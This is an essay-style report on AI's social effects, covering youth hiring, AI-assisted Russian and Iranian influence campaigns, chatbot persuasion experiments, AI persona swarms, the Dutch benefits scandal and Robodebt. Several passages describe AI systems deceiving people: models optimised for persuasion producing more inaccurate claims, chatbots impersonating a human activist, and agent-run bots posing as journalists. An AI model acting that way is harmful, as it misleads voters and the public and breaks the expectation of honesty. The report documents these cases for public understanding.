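The 19% figure probably overstates what has happened in the United States as a whole. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms, and more of their employees are in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 in a large national survey, where it was not clearly different from zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differed most in education, health and public administration. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey. Young people whom large firms no longer hire may also be finding work at smaller ones.

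*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said they were more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the study ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours, and it found no effect in early-career jobs. The work itself had changed, with new tasks such as overseeing AI. Some chatbot users had moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

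The March 2026 version of the Danish study still covers only those two years, so it can't contradict findings about American firms in 2025 and 2026. The difference in dates can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because a sizeable gap had already opened in the American payroll sample by 2024. Danish employers may have responded differently, or the Danish figures may be closer to those in the American national survey.

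The findings of French and Irish government reports are closer to those from the American payroll records. In France, DG Trésor notes an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers that could be linked to AI. It also warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. According to Gizmodo, the Irish report found that firms had adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer people rather than by dismissing existing staff.

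Canada provides the strongest evidence against blaming AI for young people's difficulties in general. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds had passed 20% by the middle of 2026, and that weak hiring explained more than 89% of the recent increase in youth unemployment. The damage was concentrated among teenagers, few of whom would have been working as accountants or programmers. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* describes a Statistics Canada study from November that reached that conclusion. Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots became widely available, both in jobs with little exposure to AI and in those with a lot.

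In an earlier Statistics Canada study with similar findings, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. According to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, growth was weaker for people without a degree, who are usually less exposed. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, attributes weaker demand for labour in Canada mostly to the business cycle.

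AI may still have had an effect in Canada despite these findings. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get a job, though AI and a weak economy can both reduce hiring. In the American payroll data, by contrast, young people's employment grew in the less exposed jobs, so a general slump explains less of what happened there.

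### Forecasts of job loss

Some people building AI expect far larger job losses than any of these studies has found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In the exposed occupations they studied, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in 43 months. At that rate, it would take about 21 years to halve.

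Amodei's warning will therefore prove right only if the decline becomes much faster. That is possible, because AI agents have gone from half-hour programming tasks to day-long ones in about a year, and the payroll records stop in June 2026. But employers need time to reorganise work around a new tool, and a model that can do a junior's tasks in a test may still need supervision.

Employers' forecasts are more modest. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that about 7,000 French firms surveyed between February and April 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But in May, Banque de France (2026) reported that among euro area firms surveyed in manufacturing and services, those that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth.

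Firms know their own hiring plans well, so these surveys are more informative than most predictions about AI. But the surveys are a poor guide to total employment, because a firm that expects to grow by using AI may take customers from competitors, who then cut jobs. Successful firms may also be more likely to invest in AI. The surveys also predate the latest models.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to forecast, and note that earlier waves of technology eventually brought more employment and higher real wages. DG Trésor says it is too early to determine even the total effect so far. Past experience is a reasonable starting point, but workers in those earlier waves could move to tasks that machines could not do, so it is a less helpful guide if AI learns the new tasks as quickly as people do.

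### When a bad job market does lasting damage

Many people who started their careers in a bad year have done well afterwards. Whether AI does lasting damage depends partly on how quickly employers reduce their staff. For example, an occupation might have 1,000 workers, with 100 leaving each year and 100 beginners replacing them. If employers need 4% fewer people each year, they can hire 60 beginners in the first year and dismiss nobody. If they need 10% fewer, they hire no beginners. Established workers start to lose their jobs only if the reduction is faster than 10% a year.

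A slow decline therefore falls almost entirely on people trying to enter the occupation, which fits the American and Irish evidence. It also attracts less attention than mass redundancies, because layoff counts don't include people who were never hired. If the decline lasts for several years, the same few cohorts bear most of it. Employers may also suffer later, because an occupation that trains no beginners now will be short of experienced people in 15 years, unless AI can do their work too by then.

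The fate of the people who aren't hired matters just as much. Somebody who wanted to be a programmer and becomes an electrician may be disappointed but needn't be worse off. The growth in less exposed jobs suggests that many young Americans are finding other work, though the payroll figures don't show whether the same people are taking those jobs or what they gave up. Canada is more worrying, because Royer and Tapp found that long-term unemployment among the young can now last almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023, even if AI is not the main reason.

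No data can yet show whether the harm will last, because the first people who could have been affected started looking for work less than four years ago. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who narrowly missed getting an exposed job and compare their earnings at 30 or 35 with those of people who got one. They would also need to know which employers had adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which ones had, because ADP had removed the firms' names from the records.

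Even lasting damage to a cohort would count as recoverable harm in the sense used here, since governments could pay for training, subsidise first jobs or support incomes. Some researchers fear that governments may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, which would make recovery much less certain.

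## AI propaganda and political persuasion

Voters can push a government to help young people who can't find work, but only if they know roughly what is happening and who is responsible. Propaganda interferes with this, and AI could make it more effective in four ways. AI makes false articles, images and recordings cheaper to produce. A chatbot can argue with people individually. AI agents could run networks of fake accounts that look like ordinary citizens. And because people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

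AI propaganda and political persuasion don't require a misaligned objective, since the AI is usually doing what its operator asked. Producing falsehoods more cheaply does little harm unless people come across them and then believe them or at least act on them. Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, are a good test of this, because the company could see what the operators typed into ChatGPT as well as what they published.

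### A Russian front in Latin America

The Russian operators ran an organisation called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, it claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. The operators used her name to hire local researchers, pay them and direct their work, and OpenAI believes these employees did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

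People therefore did most of the centre's writing. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, some of which spread. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released another clip, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

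In their most elaborate hoax, the operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed Peruvian schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators, some schools did so and sent back photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to one of them. The operators could have done all this without AI, although ChatGPT may have saved them the cost of a translator.

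OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, its highest rating for any campaign it has disrupted. But the scale doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Bolivia's denial shows that officials thought the water story was worth answering, and some people in La Paz may have heard the story only because of the denial. The operators' reports to their superior are unreliable, because the operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

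### Seven writers who did not exist

Between July 2025 and October 2026, the Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented writers. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to compare the draft with an outlet's guidelines for contributors. ChatGPT suggested changes and, once the operators had approved them, wrote a covering email to the editor. It also wrote one author's professional biography.

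A column credited to Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the invented writers, ran in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years, and found it thoughtful and suited to his readers. He didn't check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. A check might have revealed the deception, because Instagram's transparency information placed Hoskins's account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

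The articles were not necessarily false. As Mina points out, an article can fairly criticise American policy while hiding who commissioned it. A fact-checker could have checked every line of the Hoskins column without finding the deception.

The same operators used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 for spread and the comments only 2. AI can generate comments at almost no cost, but they achieved much less than persuading a few editors did. Among the 30 covert campaigns that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Even the articles often drew little reaction from readers, though one outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook.

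OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the AI. It also sees only what people do with its own models, so it could miss an operator running a freely available model on a private computer. Still, the details support its conclusion. The operators' main achievements were hiring unsuspecting researchers and getting past editors, both of which con artists could do long before ChatGPT.

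### How far a conversation can move people

Neither campaign relied on AI's ability to reply to people, which a newspaper column lacks. Personal persuasion by chatbots would damage public life if it changed many people's minds, the change lasted, and one side could do much more of it than its opponents. Researchers have now tested the first two conditions on a large scale.

About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. This was roughly four times the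 effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before the 2025 elections there, chatbots moved voters who opposed a candidate about 10 points towards that candidate.

People can move along a scale of support for a candidate without changing their vote. When Lin and colleagues asked the American participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after talking to the pro-Trump one. The chatbots' use of facts seems to have mattered a lot. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers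 told it not to use facts and evidence.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. They then compared these people's opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

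In the British experiments, telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points, although many people fear that AI will work out each person's weaknesses and exploit them. Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained them after pre-training could matter more than size.

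The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. They then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

| | Average in the experiments | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
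| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind.

Part of this looks like Goodhart's law again. In one training method, the system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most, regardless of whether it was true. For freely available models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, who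 worked on both the American and the British experiments, told Science News, "It’s not like lies are more compelling than truth". He suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more factual claims runs out of true ones.

The same training method raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need a large AI company's permission, and its safeguards won't stop them.

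*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against several groups of human persuaders in text conversations. The models beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. Coaching the debaters for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

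The AI could reply almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that its advantage came more from supplying a lot of material quickly than from skill at manipulation. A political campaign would have no reason to impose the same limits.

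### Why the effect may be smaller in an election

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money, and most campaigns can't pay voters to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, since few people may want a long, demanding discussion of politics with a chatbot. Their British participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have left after two without losing any pay. But they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike someone interrupted at home.

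Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that voters outside an experiment face many competing messages, can avoid sources they dislike, and may trust the chatbot less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT challenged people's misconceptions about economics, it was less persuasive if they saw it as politically biased. A chatbot that openly belonged to a political party would presumably have the same problem. Not every study finds that conversation helps. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

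A rough calculation shows how much these limits matter. Let N be the number of voters, r the share who have a conversation, e the effect on how they vote, and d the fraction of that effect left on election day. The number of votes gained is

N × r × e × d.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters and a campaign persuades 3% of them to talk to its chatbot a month before the election. If the conversations raise support for its candidate by 2 percentage points, as in the American experiment, and a third of that effect lasts until election day, the campaign gains 100,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 × ⅓ = 20 votes. Its opponents could offset that gain with their own chatbot.

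Suppose that half the voters already use the same AI assistant, and its maker secretly instructs it to favour one candidate when politics comes up. If the effect is the same, the gain is about 333 votes, and the other side may not know there is anything to cancel out. The third condition, that one side can do much more persuading than the other, is most likely to hold in this case. Whether it holds depends less on how clever the AI is than on who controls an assistant that people already trust.

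Another way round voters' reluctance is to hide the chatbot behind a human name. Mina describes a case Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator used the results in conversations with people who apparently didn't know they were talking to an impersonation. Operators of a romance scam in Cambodia also used chatbots to keep conversations going, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. A disguised chatbot may be as persuasive as an undisguised one. Waldron describes another study by Rand and his colleagues, in which a chatbot's arguments made people doubt conspiracy theories even if they thought it was a human expert.

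### Whether more falsehood means more believers

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study communication and misinformation, made the best-known sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. Most people see little of it, and a small minority who look for it see most of it. That minority can already find more false stories than they have time to read, so a million more from AI would make little difference. Better fakes may not help much either, because an old photograph with a false caption often works well enough. The researchers also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make them much more persuasive.

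The 2024 elections went more or less as Simon and Altay had expected. Many people had predicted that AI fakes would overwhelm voters that year, and the two returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), arguing that this had not happened. Meta reported that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's major elections. That figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine and recognised as AI, and it would miss something like the Hoskins column, which need not contain a false statement. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the prediction that fakes would overwhelm voters.

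Later evidence mostly supports the sceptics on production and tailored messages. In the British experiments, using personal information helped only very slightly. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a campaign's impact depended more on how many people its accounts reached, and how well they coordinated, than on AI-generated content alone. In August the company exposed a fake Israeli think tank whose website was full of copied academic papers. The Council on Foreign Relations found that the site listed several of the council's experts, none of whom had heard of the think tank. OpenAI found that the campaign still seemed to have reached only small audiences.

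The argument from demand has a weakness, though, because people can encounter propaganda without looking for it. The readers of the Port St. Joe Star wanted an opinion column, and somebody they trusted gave them one that was Iranian propaganda. Engagement ranking can also show people political posts they never asked for. And a falsehood doesn't always need a large or lasting audience to do harm. If a few thousand people in La Paz had believed for one afternoon that the government was about to cut off their water, they might have rushed to the shops or joined the protests before anyone could correct the story.

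The conversation experiments are a more serious challenge, because the effect they measured was several times larger than that of ordinary advertising. Once a conversation has begun, a chatbot with a good argument may create demand for its message. Sceptics would reply that a campaign must first get people into a conversation, and the experiments haven't yet tested whether it can. The 2024 elections also came before most of the progress in AI agents, so they provide little evidence about campaigns that agents could run without supervision.

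### Crowds of AI accounts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in 2026 by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, warns about such campaigns. Rand is a co-author, and so is Nick Bostrom, who is known for worrying about superintelligence but also takes this lesser harm seriously. The paper uses "swarm" to mean a large group of AI-controlled personas that keep consistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to whatever gets a response. Older networks of fake accounts could often be spotted because they posted the same text. A swarm could write something different from every account and join communities gradually, until its members seemed to be a genuine majority.

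To do real damage, a swarm would have to avoid detection by platforms. People would also have to change their views, or stop expressing them, because they thought everyone around them disagreed. The second condition is plausible, since people take cues from those around them. But Schroeder and colleagues did not measure a swarm's effect on an election, and the fake networks OpenAI has described are much less impressive.

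One of those networks probably originated in China and opposed new data centres in the United States. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), its accounts posed as US-based immigrants, workers, students and mothers. OpenAI did not think the campaign had shifted public opinion. A related network criticised American tariffs and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. It received the lowest rating on the scale because most of its posts had little or no visible engagement.

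Tom's Hardware reports on a more automated operation, a news site called The Wire by Acutus, which had published 94 articles using software that drafted and reviewed stories and sent bots, under invented reporters' names, to ask real people for quotes. The evidence comes partly from an AI detection tool, and such tools make mistakes. Critics have linked the site to OpenAI, but Landymore calls the links circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. The site was caught because someone it approached found the questions odd, which suggests that the method was not yet very good or that better examples are still undetected.

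The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July organised themselves. Persuading strangers is a different task from attacking a server, because people can get bored and stop reading. A month before the American midterm elections, DiResta (2026) wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns affect public opinion was still an open question.

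### Calling real evidence fake

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because their existence makes it easier to dismiss real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI, although thousands of people had been there. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain when the public learns that evidence can be fabricated.

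The tactic can damage public life only if enough people accept the excuse and it is hard to disprove. The Detroit claim was a poor test because so many people had filmed the crowd. A secret recording of a minister taking a bribe might have only one source, who may be unwilling to come forward.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people reports of real political scandals, in some cases followed by a statement from the politician calling the story misinformation. The false denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now offer less protection against such denials.

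The two dangers are connected, as the Bolivian case shows. The government truthfully denied the recording about the water supply. If a real employee of the water company leaks a real recording next year, the government can issue the same denial, and listeners will have a good reason to believe it. Honest writers may also lose work. PeaceVoice sensibly tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions after the Hoskins affair, but editors who grow wary of unfamiliar names will also turn away some genuine freelancers.

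Most of the harm in these cases is recoverable. Newspapers can remove an article, and voters who were misled at one election can choose differently at the next. Lost trust takes longer to repair, because false beliefs are usually corrected with better evidence, which works badly on people who have learnt to suspect all evidence. Signed recordings, named witnesses and editors who telephone their contributors would all help, though each makes publishing the truth a little slower and more expensive.

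## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and automated decisions in public institutions

Newspapers and voters can correct a government's mistakes only if they can find out about them. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters for years before parliament established what had happened. Critics of AI often cite the case because a model that scored applications for childcare benefits helped to choose whom to investigate. It is a good example of how people can lose control of an institution. Parents, journalists and members of parliament could not find out why the authority was ruining families, or make it stop, even though officials made decisions throughout and no machine resisted anyone.

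### How the tax authority chose whom to investigate

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), families on low incomes can receive up to 96% of the cost, and families on high incomes 33.3%. The tax authority pays in advance and works out afterwards what each family was entitled to. A family that earns more than it expected may therefore have to repay some of the money without having done anything wrong.

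From 2011 the government introduced harsher and more automated checks because it feared fraud. In 2013 the tax authority adopted its "risk classification model", which scored applications and renewals by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model was self-learning, meaning that it changed with experience without a programmer specifying each change. It gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that low incomes also raised the score, and that the authority used the model until July 2020.

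When the model selected a family, the authority suspended that family's payments and an official examined the file without being able to see what had produced the score. Amnesty International calls this kind of system semi-automated, because a person takes part in the decision. Human review, often proposed as a safeguard, offers little protection when the reviewer knows only that a computer found the file suspicious.

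The model also measured the wrong thing if the aim was to catch criminals. It scored the risk of inaccuracy, and most people who fill in a form wrongly are not committing fraud. As a second proxy objective, the authority had to show that its new methods were efficient by recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their cost, and clearing innocent families did not help it do so.

### From a missing signature to a ruinous debt

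The rules on repayment turned small mistakes into large debts. If a parent had not signed the contract with the childcare provider, or had paid their own share late, the authority could demand back everything the parent had received and stop future payments.

Suppose two families each spend €12,500 a year on childcare, and both forget to sign the contract. The poorer family, entitled to 96% of its costs, would owe €12,000 for that year, while the other, entitled to 33.3%, would owe about €4,160. The poorer family would owe almost three times as much because it needed more help.

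Officials could label parents as fraudsters however minor the error was. If those parents had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, the authority assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. These parents had to repay the whole sum at once rather than in instalments. The authority used the €3,000 limit only to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Both families in the example would be over that limit.

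Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and marriages broke down. In September 2026 the government was still reporting to parliament on help for young people who had been taken into care from affected families (1848.nl, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, 2026).

### Failed appeals, the inquiry and the resignation

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often received no answer, and they could hardly supply a missing document without knowing which one it was. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for disputes with public bodies, accepted the authority's view that the law required it to reclaim the whole benefit, so parents could lose even if they proved that their mistake was trivial.

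The government had plenty of warnings. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, and in 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Some officials also objected, including the lawyer Sandra Palmen, who is now the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

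The affair became widely known in 2018. Investigative journalists and members of parliament kept pressing the issue, and in July 2020 parliament set up a committee of inquiry. Its report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* adds that the tax authority had obstructed investigations and the government had misled parliament. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government.

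### Compensation in 2026

By October 2026, about 70,000 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims. Every victim gets at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that, and the average was about €40,400, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The state has also cancelled or paid off nearly all the debts of parents who got into difficulty at the time. Families that used every scheme except the one for additional damages received an average of about €117,500 in money and support, according to answers in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications.

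Claims for additional damages, such as lost income or medical costs, are taking much longer. More than 20,000 parents had made one by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 in total, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Four in five parents choose an independent foundation to handle their claim, and it was completing about 300 a month in September. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation needs to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. At 300 a month, it would finish the same number of claims around the summer of 2029. The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, and each year of delay would add about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie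 sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

In June the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Much of the dispute is about parents who lost their benefits for supposedly not answering letters. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete, because the postal records show that the authority sent a standard letter but not whether or how the parent replied. To settle the matter, officials would have to reassess every case, including each parent's own account, and she refuses to put families through that again. Her decision is humane, but it means nobody will ever know exactly how many people the authority wronged.

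### How much of the harm came from the model

Most of the damage seems to have come from the law and the officials rather than the model, though nobody can divide it precisely between the three. In its report on the model, Amnesty International describes it as "a small but important" part of the scandal and does not blame it for all the harm.

Some of the harm came before the tax authority started using the model in 2013. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes how Chermaine Leysner received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008.

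The tests officials now use to decide whether the authority was biased against a parent also concern how people handled the case. Palmen's letter lists five, including whether the authority stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, or refused payment over the slightest irregularity. None of the five involves a risk score, but they were designed for awarding compensation, and the model may well have selected a parent whose payments stopped without an individual assessment.

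An invented example shows why the repayment rule mattered so much. Suppose officials check 1,000 families that each received €12,000, and a typical mistake is worth €300. If officials pick the families at random, 10% have made a mistake, compared with 20% if they use a model that is good at finding mistakes.

| What a family with a mistake must repay | Total if officials choose at random | Total if the model chooses |
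|---|---|---|
| Only the €300 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| The whole €12,000 | €1.2 million | €2.4 million |

In this example, the model doubles the total, while the rule multiplies it by 40. A more accurate model would have made things worse by identifying more families to punish for trivial errors.

The model caused a separate harm by influencing who was punished. Choosing families partly by nationality is discriminatory even if the total number of investigations stays the same, and it wrongs a family even if an official later clears them. The model also tended to select poorer families, who had the most to repay. Amnesty International found that the authority had not assessed the human rights risks before using the model, although anyone reading the list of inputs could have questioned "Dutch citizenship: yes/no".

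### Robodebt, a similar failure without advanced AI

Australia made a comparable mistake with simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, its government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

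This works for people with steady earnings but not for students or casual workers. Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. The calculation then produces a debt of

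13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525,

although the person owes nothing. To disprove it, they had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. Officials had previously done much of this checking themselves, often by asking employers.

In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts about the scheme's legality before it began.

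Robodebt relied on division by 26, which shows that a scheme doesn't need a complicated algorithm to get out of control. The Dutch and Australian governments both wanted to recover money, assumed that a computer's flags were probably right, and left it to people with little money or legal help to prove otherwise. Software let them do this to far more people than officials could have investigated by hand.

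### The claim that AI destroys institutions

The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) think AI will damage institutions even if governments avoid such crude mistakes. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, rather than a particular hospital. An institution survives because people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence, and it adapts because they can argue about its rules. According to *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026), Hartzog and Silbey think AI usually erodes institutions while working as its makers intend.

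Hartzog and Silbey begin with expertise. If an AI's work is good, they argue, staff stop practising the skill and experienced people no longer pass on what they know. If it is bad, somebody has to find and repair the errors. They conclude that the institution loses either way. This resembles the worry about occupations that stop training beginners, though here the danger is that nobody will be able to tell whether the machine is right.

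Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the moments at which people stop to think or object. When an insurer's software rejects a medical claim, the patient may learn only that the treatment will cost more. The software contains a rule about who deserves care, but nobody affected can see it or argue for an exception. They add that a machine has no career to risk by defying its superiors, and contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on.

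Finally, they think AI isolates people. Staff who consult a flattering chatbot instead of a colleague get less practice at disagreeing with one another and lose the mutual respect that makes them accept an institution's rules.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, describes how Hartzog and Silbey apply their argument to particular institutions. Judges must give reasons for their decisions and answer for them, and Hartzog and Silbey fear that this accountability will disappear as courts build AI into their decisions. They accept that AI may help academics with research, but think the harm to universities as places where people learn from one another over years will outweigh the gains. News organisations face large amounts of cheaply produced and false material, and if they use AI to keep up, they may lose the habits and public trust that allow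 them to report with authority.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Hartzog and Silbey support the claim about expertise with a survey in which office workers said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. For the claim about isolation, they cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for whoever gets it. About half thought the colleague who sent it was less capable, and 42% thought them less trustworthy. Both findings are believable, but they are people's own reports about their work and colleagues, and neither survey measured whether a court or university had become worse at its job or was likely to collapse.

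They also write that AI systems rarely generate truly original ideas, because the systems can only recombine what is in their training data. This is harder to defend now that Claude and Alpöge have found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although in late November mathematicians could not yet say how many new ideas the proof contained.

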